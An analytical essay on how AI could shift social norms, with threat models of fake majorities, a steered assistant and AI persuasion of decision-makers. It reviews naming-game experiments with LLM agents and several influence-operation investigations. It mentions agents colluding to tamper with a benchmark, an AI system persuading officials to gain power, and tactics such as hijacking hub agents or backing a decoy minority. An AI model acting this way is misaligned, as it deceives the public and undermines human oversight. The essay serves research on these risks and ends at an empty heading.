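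Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put each of 127 people in a group chat with three AI agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, only one did, and in a third, the number opposing grew from one to three. On factual statements, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and furthest. The differences between conditions were smaller and less consistent on questions of value.

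This pattern fits the information cascade better than the other two mechanisms, because people seemed to treat agreement among the agents as evidence about the facts. Earlier research described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also supports this explanation, finding that people conform less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but conform more to robots when the answer is uncertain.

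Chatbots can also exert social pressure, at least when they seem to belong to a person's own group. *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (2026) reports a simulated group discussion in which chatbots urged participants to donate to Save the Children. Participants rated the peer pressure at 4.75 when the chatbots shared their group identity, compared with 3.11 when the chatbots did not. Participants also thought donating was more normal when the identity was shared. This may be a more serious finding than the results with plainly artificial strangers, because a campaign could give its fake accounts whatever identity its targets share.

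In Lee and Lee's experiment, suspicion sometimes protected participants from the agents' influence. Those who thought the agents were repetitive or scripted often inferred that the agents were coordinating, and held more firmly to their original view. Some dismissed the agents that supported them as yes-men and took the lone dissenter more seriously. But when the opposition grew gradually, some participants became more confident, as if each new opponent were fresh evidence.

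Suspecting a bot doesn't always remove its influence. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes a bot that argued for accurate beliefs. Afterwards, 51% of the treatment group said they had interacted with a bot, compared with 22% of the control group. If both groups were equally prone to false alarms, about 37% of the treatment group had really noticed it. The bot still influenced participants. They also tended to follow other humans whose views were close to the bot's, so it changed which people they would hear from later.

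Resistance can also fade. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a game in which humans and AI agents had to agree on how to describe a shape. People at first resisted expressions from partners they took to be AI, but gave way as those expressions came closer to what the rest of the group was saying.

Labels identify AI participants more reliably than readers' own guesses do. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that a bot that added missing arguments broadened the discussion even when everyone knew it was an AI. An argument can be useful whoever makes it, but a vote counts toward a majority only if a person cast it. Labels could therefore be much better at correcting people's estimates of how many others hold a view than at reducing the influence of an argument.

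The field experiment by Oda and colleagues compared a labelled bot with an apparent human on Reddit between April 2025 and January 2026. In each of 2,442 cases, they gave a user either nothing or a small public award, which came with a message of praise or a note about a lottery. Recipients were more likely to reply to the apparent human. But no kind of award significantly increased how much people posted over the next 12 hours, and lottery awards from the bot seemed to reduce it. There was little sign of an effect on other users. Recipients of one kind of award had more popular posts afterward, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

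This is one of the few tests outside the laboratory of whether an artificial nudge spreads between real people, and it found almost no spread. But the test was mild, because one compliment doesn't look like a majority, and Oda and colleagues warn that bots that imitate human conversation might have more effect.

### What the warning about AI swarms documents and what it predicts

An article in *Science* by Schroeder and colleagues makes the best-known argument that AI will make fake majorities more effective. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep the same identities over time, coordinate while varying what they write, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could place the same message in many separate communities and "like" its own posts. People who saw apparently independent strangers agreeing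 would take this *synthetic consensus* as a sign of what their peers think.

Some of what the article describes has already happened. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI companies would collect them as training data. In laboratory studies, language models have also changed people's firmly held beliefs.

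The best-measured campaign that Schroeder and colleagues cite failed to persuade people. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that it depended on human workers, whose cost and speed limited what it could try. AI removes that limit, but cheaper writing alone wouldn't have solved the agency's other problem, that most people saw little of its output. An AI swarm would have to get into conversations that the agency's accounts did not reach, an ability they predict but do not measure.

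The harms to democracy are also predictions, which the article calls "conditional claims that may materialize". They include synthetic consensus, mass harassment that drives critics out of public life, and doubts about elections that make emergency rule acceptable. The predicted harassment resembles a spiral of silence in which people are right to fear speaking out. The article cites Centola's naming experiment for its claim that swarms may tip norms into action. The experiment supports the idea that a committed minority can change a convention, but it didn't test whether a crowd of online accounts can change a political norm.

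Schroeder and colleagues also describe trends that could limit the damage. People may move to smaller groups or rely more on verified news outlets, and platforms have a commercial reason to act before their users leave.

### The campaigns investigators have found

Some of the predicted capabilities appeared within months. A New York Times investigation from September 2026, summarised in the Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, found that groups in Iran and China and two private Israeli firms had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening the accounts to coordinating their posts.

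One of the firms, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked. These accounts posted for and against Israel's prime minister before an election. In one of the few public statements about results, IntelEye's co-founder said the agents' comments had not been very successful at attracting engagement. But the co-founder also described the project as defensive research and denied that the firm runs influence campaigns, and so had a motive to play down the effect.

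Reports from other companies mostly give numbers of accounts. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who had generated material about American technology policy. One group produced comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Two months later, TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that the social network X had identified 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, 200 of which posted content against AI. Some of these posts amplified what real Americans had written. This kind of amplification changes the share of people who seem to hold an opinion without inventing the opinion, because it makes some real people more visible than others.

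The operation OpenAI rated most serious of those described here relied more on false authority than on a false crowd. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian group behind a fake think tank in Latin America and an Iranian group that invented journalists. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the think tank had real employees who did not know whom they were working for. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026), real news outlets published nearly 100 of the Iranian group's articles.

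Getting articles into real newspapers is better evidence of reach than owning many accounts, but it is little evidence of synthetic consensus, because a reader who trusts an article by an invented journalist is relying on the newspaper, not on the number of people who agree. The Russian group used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. These reports are weak evidence of impact, since people have a reason to exaggerate to their superiors.

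DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, writes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still uncertain whether these campaigns influence public opinion. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes swarms as a plausible near-future development. According to the paper, the nearest threat is likely to be a hybrid in which AI supplies the volume and people supply the local knowledge and credibility.

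Counts of accounts, posts and articles measure what a campaign produced. None of these reports gives the share of voices in a given conversation that were fake, or measures how far those voices moved readers' estimates of what other people think. Both numbers are needed to apply the arithmetic from the start of this section.

Bots may also harm a movement without changing anyone's views. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) finds that in Black Lives Matter networks, communities where humans had more contact with bots later had weaker ties between humans. A behaviour that needs reinforcement would spread less easily through such a community. However, the association was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis, and bots may have been drawn to communities whose ties were already weakening.

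People can also mistake real supporters for bots, which makes support seem lower than it is. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by the social network analysis company Graphika, examined viral claims that attacks on a Russian company's data centres had silenced the bots behind support for Germany's AfD, Britain's Reform UK and Trump's MAGA movement, and found no notable decline in activity. If readers of the original discussion dismissed half of its 100 real supporters as fakes, they would see 50 people in favour out of 950, or about 5%. Some potential supporters would then stay out because their thresholds no longer seemed to be met, even though no fake account had posted anything.

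## How AI agents behave as members of a spreading network

The fake accounts in the previous section mattered because people counted them as adopters. AI agents can also be influenced by how many others have adopted something. If someone lets an AI assistant choose their messaging app, whether they switch depends on how many existing users the assistant requires before choosing a new one. Agents that exchange messages can also pick up habits from one another without human involvement. In both cases, the agent has its own adoption threshold, which may be very different from a person's.

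Large groups of agents already exist. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026 and worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring.

### The naming game among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents, all running on the same language model, play the naming game. In each turn, two random agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt told each agent the results of its last five turns, but not that it belonged to a group. Groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested.

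When the list contained only Q and M, all 40 groups running on Meta's Llama 3.1 settled on M, even though agents with no history chose each letter about half the time. The preference appeared only after agents had played a few turns. An agent that had said M and then Q, and failed to match both times, said M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it said Q next only 45% of the time. Testing individual agents before they had any history would have missed this bias.

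Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always said the other letter. The table shows how many it took to overturn the convention.

| Model | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |

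The critical mass ranged from 2% to 67%, and the upper figure is a majority. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q even without committed agents, so Q was never a stable convention for them. The Llama 3 figures are not strictly comparable with the rest because those agents played in larger groups and remembered only three turns.

A small bias can produce differences this large. In the memory model described earlier, agents that say whichever name was more common in their last five encounters have a critical mass of 17%. This falls to 3% if they favour the new name enough to switch after hearing it in two of the five, and rises to 40% if they need to hear it in four. Of the four models, Claude's groups had the weakest preference for one name over the other, and their critical mass of 21% is one agent more than the unbiased rule predicts for a group of 24.

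### Larger groups and better-connected agents

Group size can determine which convention wins. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), that used four models and eleven pairs of words. Interaction sometimes strengthened agents' existing preference, sometimes reversed it and sometimes created a new one. Above a certain group size, every run ended with the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. In a large group, a minority promoting the disfavoured word would therefore usually face the harder of the two tasks in the table.

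A group can also be too large to agree. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) mentions an experiment by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which agents agreed on an arbitrary choice only in groups below a certain size. That size again depended on the model.

Passaro and colleagues simulated populations of 10,000 agents that could talk only to their own contacts. They took the agents' responses from the group-size study's records of how its four models respond to every possible five-turn history. In the most uneven network, about half the agents had four or five contacts, while a few hubs had between 36 and 100. The median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents were hubs, 16% when they were a random sample, and 35% when they were the agents with the fewest contacts.

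These three figures are much closer together if one counts messages instead of agents, because hubs take part in more encounters. By a rough calculation from the reported numbers of contacts, the best-connected 3% of agents supply about 18% of the messages the others receive, a random 16% supply 16%, and the least-connected 35% supply about 17%. This fits the earlier finding that a minority can be smaller if it speaks more often. To know how many hijacked agents a system could tolerate, an operator would need to know how much each agent talks.

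Hubs slowed complex contagion in Centola and Macy's simulations because they were hard to convert. An attacker who takes control of a hub does not have to convert it.

### Twelve models compared with people

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar naming game on models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. The committed agents made up 10% to 40% of a group of 24. Bin Tareaf defined the critical mass as the smallest share tested that overturned the convention in at least half the runs.

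| Result | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Critical mass of 20% | 2 |
| Critical mass of 30% | 2 |
| Critical mass of 40% | 3 |
| Convention survived every share tested | 2 |
| No convention formed | 2 |
| Bin Tareaf did not run the test | 1 |

None of the seven estimates falls between 21% and 25%, the range Bin Tareaf takes from Centola's experiment with people. This means little for the two models at 20%, because 20% and 21% of 24 agents differ by less than one agent (4.8 versus 5.04). The difference from people is clearer for the five models that needed a committed minority of 30% or more, and for the two whose conventions survived one of 40%.

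In five of the models, both agents in each of the first twenty pairs chose the first name in the list, which was in the same order for every agent. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, agreement took 75 to 129 turns instead of 50, but these models still settled on the same names. A simulation of the classical naming game took about 2,000 turns. The agents apparently started with a shared preference and needed little negotiation. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so the order of the letters can't explain their results.

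Small changes to the prompt sometimes mattered more than the size of the minority. With the model Phi-3, describing an agent's character in a table instead of a sentence reduced the share of runs that formed a convention from 90% to zero. Telling agents based on a small version of Llama 3.1 to be self-interested raised that share from zero to 100%. A critical mass measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for the same model with a different prompt.

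### Estimating thresholds from choices

The naming game shows how a whole group responds, while *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Feng, Hitz and colleagues, 2025) estimates individual thresholds from people's choices. Feng and colleagues used data from 277 people who had chosen between energy policies and 284 who had chosen between messaging apps. Each person made 14 choices, picking one of three options or none. The options differed in features such as cost or security, and in the percentage of the person's friends who already supported or used them. The researchers then gave similar tasks to five language models and told them to answer as particular participants, described by traits such as age, income and education.

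The method assumes that people add up the value of an option's features and the value of having friends who chose it. If U₀ is the value of choosing nothing, U_A is the value of the option's features, and γ is the extra value if all of a person's friends have chosen it, then the person's threshold is

τ = (U₀ − U_A) / γ

Suppose choosing nothing is worth 3 to someone, a policy's features are worth 2, and unanimous support from friends would add 4. The threshold is (3 − 2)/4, or 25%. If unanimous support added 8 instead, the threshold would be 12.5%. If the features were worth 3.5, the threshold would be negative, and the person would support the policy whatever their friends did. If the features were worth −2, the threshold would be 125%, and no amount of support from friends would be enough.

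All five models had lower average thresholds than people in both experiments. This seems to be mainly because they gave more weight to what friends did, since their other preferences were broadly similar to people's. When people chose policies, friends' support accounted for 13% of the importance of all features, compared with 24% to 51% for four of the models. GPT-5 mini was a partial exception at 12%, though each additional supportive friend still had more influence on it than on people. Feng and colleagues also suggest that models may give less weight to costs, uncertainty and reputational damage, which would lower their thresholds further.

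People and AI models differed in the distribution of their thresholds as well as the average. Many people had thresholds near zero or near 100%, while the thresholds of most AI models were concentrated near zero. A population of agents would therefore contain fewer of the high-threshold members who, in threshold models, stop a cascade by refusing to join.

Feng and colleagues simulated the spread of 36 policies and 36 apps through 18 networks of school friendships, starting with 1% of the members. When agents running on GPT-3.5, an older model, replaced 20% of the people, policies received 1.14 times as much support on average, and 2.22 times as many members switched to a new app.

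These multipliers include the agents' own choices, so they don't show how many more people adopted. Suppose 14% of members would adopt an app in a network of only people. If agents made up 20% of the mixed network and all of them adopted the app, while people behaved as before, total adoption would be 20% + 0.80 × 14%, or about 31%, which is 2.2 times as much. The agents' influence on people could therefore account for much of the increase or very little of it.

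The simulations also assume that people give an agent's choice as much weight as a friend's, and that nobody gains or loses contacts as the behaviour spreads. Feng and colleagues note that people who recognise an agent might discount its choice, but might also trust it more in areas where they rely on algorithms. Equal weight seems more reasonable for apps than for policies, because an assistant that moves its owner to a new messaging app adds a real user whom friends can reach there, while one that supports an energy policy doesn't add a voter.

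### Why a belief can outlast the agents that spread it

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how agents respond to a claim that some of their peers accept. They told an agent how many of its ten peers believed a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, and calculated the probability that the agent would believe it too.

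This probability followed an S-shaped curve, as expected in complex contagion. With the model Mistral-7B, it passed 50% at about two peers for a forecast of 22°C, five for 35°C and ten for 45°C. With Qwen2.5-3B, a plausible forecast needed the support of three experts or more than nine unreliable peers. The curve partly reflects the prompt, which told agents that they tended to accept a claim if enough trusted peers did. Agents that the prompt described as highly sceptical never accepted a forecast, however many peers believed it.

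Banerjee and Moghaddas then connected 30 Qwen agents in a network. As in Centola's experiment with the health forum, spread was wider in clustered networks, where a forecast reached 67% of agents on average, compared with 43% in random ones.

In a further test, agents could also give up a belief. A second prompt told agents that had accepted the forecast how many of their peers still did, and asked whether they would keep or abandon the belief. The researchers gradually raised the share of committed believers from zero to 40%, then lowered it back to zero. An implausible forecast spread only once the committed minority was large, but the whole group then kept accepting it even after no committed believers were left.

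The false belief was harder to establish than to maintain because an agent's situation changes once the group agrees. At first, an undecided agent sees few believers and has to judge a forecast of 45°C largely on its plausibility. Later, the agent holds the belief and sees that all its peers do too, and agents in that position nearly always kept it. The gap between establishing and maintaining the belief was widest for the least plausible forecast. If the belief took over abruptly, the reported gaps imply that establishing a forecast of 22°C required a committed minority of roughly 7%, and 45°C required roughly 30%.

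This is the hysteresis described earlier for threshold models, measured here in language models. The researchers removed the belief's committed supporters but didn't add committed opponents or show the agents a thermometer reading, so the belief might still be easy to correct. The groups were also small, and both language models were far less capable than leading ones.

### How much influence survives a chain of agents

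Agents often work in sequence, with each receiving the previous one's conclusion. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) tested whether the effects of manipulation persist as conclusions pass from one agent to the next. In 32 real cases from 2025, chains of three agents judged whether voters should remove a Taiwanese politician from office. Every agent saw the same official evidence. The first also saw ten genuine social media comments, mostly in favour of removal, and each later agent also saw the previous agent's verdict and reasons.

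The comments moved the first agent 0.171 towards removal on a scale from −1 to +1, or about half a step on the seven-point scale it used. The second agent shifted by 0.105 and the third by 0.078, so the effect fell by 54% over two handoffs. When all three agents saw the comments, the later ones stayed further from their original view.

The influence shrank because later agents partly returned to their own reading of the evidence. When the verdict an agent received differed from the one it would have reached alone, it changed that verdict 42% of the time. On average, the agent moved the verdict about a quarter of the way toward its own view.

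The written reasons carried most of the influence that survived. Without them, the later agents' average drift from their own verdicts fell from 0.097 to 0.021. Removing the numerical verdict and confidence rating instead reduced it only to 0.067. Only 5% of the reasons repeated a claim from the comments, so someone checking the messages for planted claims would usually find none.

In a chain, each agent passes its conclusion to only one other. If each passed it to two others, and they responded as the agents in the chain did, the shifts would total 0.17 for the first agent, 0.21 for the next two combined and 0.31 for the four after that combined. The total would grow at each step even though each agent moved less than the one it heard from. Whether that led to a cascade of decisions would depend on how many agents were close enough to changing their verdict for a small shift to tip them.

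A change in an agent's stated view is also an unreliable guide to what it does next. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tried to persuade agents on a political topic, then gave them an unrelated task. When the task was web research, these agents took 56% longer and visited 16% more websites than agents that had first had a neutral conversation. However, the types of agent that were easier to persuade didn't reliably change their behaviour more. Agents that had no conversation behaved more like the persuasion group than like the neutral group, so the neutral conversation may account for much of the difference.

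### Evidence about AI groups and simulations of people

Researchers can use these experiments to study groups of AI agents, or to study people by treating the agents as substitutes. Only the second use requires the agents to resemble people. Critics whom Bin Tareaf cites argue that models in a naming game may be reproducing published experiments from their training data. That would undermine a comparison with human groups, but it would matter much less to a company whose agents run on Llama 3, because one committed agent among 48 still overturned the weaker convention.

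Such a company would still have to repeat the test on its own system, because the critical mass depends on the model, the prompt, the agents' memory and the network. Ashery and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and Bin Tareaf warns that the benchmark of small models doesn't show how the most advanced models behave.

The case for using agents to simulate people is much weaker, and Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat their agents as proxies for people. Bin Tareaf's benchmark also included a game in which four players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a shared fund. In the first round, eight of eleven models paid in about as much as people do. By the last round none did, because people's contributions usually fall over time and only one model's fell. A simulated society that starts like a human one may therefore develop quite differently, and a cascade forecast depends on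 how the society develops.

There is also no simple way to correct for the difference. Feng and colleagues warn that simulations with language models may overestimate how far a behaviour would spread among people, because the models' thresholds are too low. But most of the models in Bin Tareaf's naming game were harder to tip than people, so simulations based on them would underestimate it. A simulation of voters might put the critical mass at 2% if it used Llama 3 agents and at 67% if it used Llama 2 agents, and neither figure would be evidence about real voters.

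## Which AI manipulation threat models need a cascade

A population's thresholds matter only if the feared harm depends on change spreading from person to person. The cascade argument in the first section has four premises: (1) AI changes a small fraction of people, (2) these people act like a committed minority, (3) their share of the population is above the critical mass, and (4) the behaviour spreads by social reinforcement. Some kinds of AI manipulation could do great damage if only premise 1 holds, and one kind could do so even if none of the four holds.

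| Method | Who could do it | Premises needed | What could stop it | Does harm need a cascade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting many people | A government or a rich campaign | 1 for a vote, all four for a norm | Few people agree to talk, and effects fade | Not in a close vote |
| Mobilising sympathisers | Any group that can reach its supporters | 1 for a vote or a single action, all four for a mass movement | Supporters act once and then stop | Only if success takes far more people than the campaign can reach |
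| Faking a majority | Anyone who can run many accounts | 3 and 4 (the accounts themselves satisfy 2) | Account removal, suspicion, contact with real people | Usually, unless someone powerful believes the fakes |
| Steering all users of one assistant | The company, an insider, or a government that controls either | 1 | Leaks, testing, users who leave | No |
| Persuading a few decision-makers | Lobbyists, foreign agents or an AI system itself | None | Colleagues, advisers and legal checks | No |

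### When a small direct shift is enough

Suppose 1,000 people vote and a candidate loses by 495 to 505, a margin of one point. If ten of the opponent's voters (1% of all voters) switch sides, the candidate wins by 505 to 495, though six would be enough. None of them has to influence anyone else or stay persuaded after polling day.

The campaign in the earlier example held one open conversation with 5% of a population. About 1% of the population had changed their views immediately afterward, and 0.4% still had a month later. In this election, the campaign would win if it held the conversations in the last few days, but lose by 499 to 501 if it held them a month earlier. Views on candidates seem harder to change than views on policies, so a real campaign might need an even closer race.

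Winning by mobilisation takes eleven extra voters instead of six switchers, because a new voter adds a vote without taking one from the other side. Keeping an opponent at home also changes the margin by only one vote. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. If one in a hundred had stayed at home because of the calls, up to 200 votes would have been lost.

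Outside elections, if a chatbot encouraged a hundred people to threaten the same official, they could drive that official out of the job without anyone else joining them. But a general strike fails unless far more people take part than most campaigns could mobilise directly.

### When a large persuaded share changes nothing

Suppose a population has a mean threshold of 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and almost nobody is taking part. A campaign then persuades 40% of these people, permanently lowering their thresholds by 20 points. Participation stays near zero because hardly anyone is willing to go first. The campaign has lowered the tipping point from 78% to 71%, but this would matter only if something else brought participation close to 71%.

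A poll of this population would show a huge change of opinion, and a secret ballot might well go against the norm, since voters don't need to see others act first. But the norm would be unchanged. A norm persisted in this way in the baseline groups of the colour experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, which all kept choosing blue after everyone had come to prefer green.

### Fake majorities and the people who believe them

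A campaign that fakes a majority to change a norm needs a cascade, because real people have to respond to the fake accounts and then to one another. A single real dissenter may do a lot to prevent that cascade. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people went along about a third of the time with a group that was unanimously and obviously wrong. The rate fell to between 5% and 10% when one other person broke the unanimity.

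A fake majority can also do harm by misleading one powerful reader. In Collier's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says he finds out what people think about a subject by looking at Reddit and Twitter and treating the commenters as representative, even though he knows bots could easily exploit this. A minister or newspaper editor with the same habit might change a policy or a headline in response to a public mood that doesn't exist, even if the fake majority met nobody else's threshold.

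### One assistant with many users

The company behind a popular assistant already has an audience. An insider could add a hidden instruction after the pre-release tests, or train the model to behave differently only in the month before an election. A government could also pressure the company to do either.

Suppose half of the 1,000 voters use such an assistant. If it had the 1-point effect on users that Kalla's team estimated for covert persuasion, it would change five votes and produce a tie. That estimate was compatible with no effect, so the example shows how small an effect would be enough, not what is likely to happen.

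Steering one dominant assistant is more dangerous than steering one of many because all its users move in the same direction. If ten equally popular assistants each moved their users by one point in a random direction, the effects would partly cancel, typically leaving a net shift of about 0.3 points. If everyone used the same assistant, the shift would be the full point.

Collier doubts that subtle steering is easy. Models from different companies, including Chinese ones, tend to give similar answers on controversial questions, apparently because they learned from similar texts. Efforts to make Grok, xAI's chatbot, more political have had limited success. Kokotajlo replied that a competent manipulator would avoid anything so obvious and aim for "a very slight tilt". But to train a model to do this, the company would have to measure whether users were changing their minds, which is hard over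 the weeks or months that matter. Kokotajlo doesn't think any company is doing it.

### Persuading the people who decide

Some decisions depend on so few people that the rest of the population need not change. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of AI companies are the obvious first targets for an AI system that wants power. Their companies' models talk to almost a billion people and write software that runs almost everywhere. A lobbyist or a foreign intelligence service might similarly use AI to manipulate a minister.

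The essay gives only weak evidence that such people are easy to manipulate. It cites chatbot users whose delusions ruined their lives, but concedes that they are probably more mentally ill than average. It also reports a friend's objection that society, unlike software, notices an attack and adapts. One reader added that evolution has long selected humans for persuasiveness, so AI may surpass people at persuasion later than at mathematics. AI has already outperformed expert human persuaders in experiments, but no experiment appears to have tested whether it can get an official to approve something harmful.

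The risk also depends on how many people must approve a decision. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of persuading each of five officials to approve a request. If they judge independently, the chance of approval is 41% when any one of them can approve it alone, and 0.001% when all five must. But if all five take advice from the same assistant, their judgements are not independent, and the chance that all five approve could be close to 10%.

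### What the worried and the sceptical predicted

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that AI persuasion could be dangerous, mainly through assistants and companions. Barnes thought that people probably exaggerated the effects of existing online persuasion, and that evolution should have made it hard for untrusted strangers to manipulate humans. But friends and partners probably influence people much more, and AI companions could offer everyone that kind of long personal contact. Persuasion is also easy to train because developers can ask people whether an argument convinced them, whereas checking that an explanation is correct takes an expert.

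Barnes feared that ideological groups would use such systems to keep their members and children loyal, leaving society divided into closed camps or under stable authoritarian rule. This could happen without a tipping point, because the harm would build up gradually as people relied on their assistants. However, Barnes guessed that this threat was perhaps ten times smaller than the threat from AI systems pursuing their own goals.

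Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that persuasion tools would probably improve gradually, but that even small improvements could matter, such as one that made an idea spread 10% more effectively. The effect of such an improvement depends on k, the number of further people each believer persuades. If k rises from 0.20 to 0.22, each initial convert leads to 1.28 believers in total instead of 1.25. If k rises from 0.95 to 1.045, a chain that would have ended at about 20 believers per convert keeps growing. A 10% improvement could therefore start a cascade, but only for an idea whose k was already close to 1.

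Kokotajlo made more specific forecasts in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). By 2024, political campaigns would be training models to produce whatever content moved opinion, and chatbots would be nudging their users towards approved views. By 2026, the internet would have split into four territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, each with its own censorship and propaganda.

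Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, argue that AI manipulation is unlikely to have much effect on elections in democracies. They see attention as the main bottleneck, because a message has no effect unless someone sees it, and voters already see more messages than they can take in. They also argue that producing more false content achieves little when anyone who wants it can already find plenty. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect.

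Research on older persuasion techniques gives similar reasons for doubt. Feeley and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of a sales technique in which the seller makes an unreasonably large request, then a smaller one. The technique made people more likely to say yes to the smaller request, but not significantly more likely to do what they had agreed to.

The 2024 elections went largely as the sceptics expected. Tech Policy Press reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered the results. Linzer and Harper (2025) warn in *Countdown to the Midterms* that this success "should not be mistaken for stability".

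Later evidence supports Simon and Altay's argument about reach. Very few of the voters whom Kalla's team invited to use its chatbot agreed. But Simon and Altay also wrote that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, and newer models have since outperformed both expert humans and standard campaign adverts.

Kokotajlo told Collier that the propaganda forecast had "basically missed", but he was very uncertain because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. AI-run networks of thousands of accounts have now appeared, but investigators have not shown that they changed many minds. The internet has not split into four territories. Kokotajlo underestimated chatbot use, forecasting hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026 when the true number was already in the billions.

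Barnes's main worry is still largely untested. The covert experiment by Kalla's team lasted eight weeks and used an ordinary assistant, not a companion that someone had trusted for years. Simon and Altay's argument about attention is also weaker here, because an assistant already has its users' attention. They cite a survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information. That share may have grown. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that millions now use chatbots to find information about elections.

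### When two committed minorities compete

The simplest tipping models have one committed minority and no committed opponents. In politics, a campaign to change a norm usually meets people equally determined to keep it. *Evolution of opinions on social networks in the presence of competing committed groups* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2011), from the group whose simulation produced the 10% figure, adds such opponents.

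As in the earlier naming game, a share c of the population always says the new name, A, and almost everyone else starts with the old name, B. In this version, a share h always says B. This adds two terms to the earlier equations, −ha in the rate for a and (3/2)hm in the rate for b, which mirror the terms for c. Solving the new equations for a large population in which anyone can meet anyone gives the critical mass for A.

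| Committed to the old name | Critical mass for the new name |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 12.9% |
| 15% | 15.3% |
| 16.2% or more | No sudden tipping |

Adding defenders raises the critical mass, but by less than the number of defenders added. Sparse networks seem to tip slightly more easily. In a simulated network of 200 people with about six contacts each, where 10% were defenders, a 10% minority was still stuck after 2,500 steps, while a 12.5% minority won over most of the network within 250 steps.

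The table shows that the larger of two committed minorities doesn't always win in practice, although Wyse and Foxall summarise earlier research as finding that it does. In a large population, if 11% were committed to A and 10% to B, the 11% would almost never overturn B, because most other people start with B and keep reinforcing it.

When the two minorities are the same size, p, the population can settle into a state dominated by either name only if 1 − 6p − p² is above zero, which requires p to be below √10 − 3, or 16.2%. Above that level, the only stable state is one in which both names survive. If each minority is 20% of the population, 43% of people know only A, 43% know only B and 14% know both. Raising only A's minority to 21% changes the shares who know just one name to 47% for A and 39% for B, and raising it to 25% changes them to 56% and 32%. Each extra committed person still wins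 over others, but no cascade converts nearly everyone.

Xie and colleagues suggest that US opinion on climate change may be deadlocked in this way. If AI made both sides of a dispute more committed, it could therefore make a sudden takeover by either side less likely and the division longer-lasting. That would be closer to the closed camps Barnes feared than to a successful cascade.

A small committed minority can help a rival minority win over the majority. *Divide-and-conquer policy in the Naming Game* (Ma, Cross and colleagues, 2023) simulated a population in which most people used the name B without being committed to it, while two minorities were committed to A and C. As the minority for C grew to about 7.7% of the population, the critical mass for A fell, because C's supporters also weakened B. Beyond that point, the critical mass for A rose, because A had to compete with C. A manipulator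 might therefore benefit from secretly supporting a small rival to its own cause. This result, like the others on competing minorities, comes from a model in which people have no reason to prefer one name to another.

### Counter-persuasion, backlash and removal

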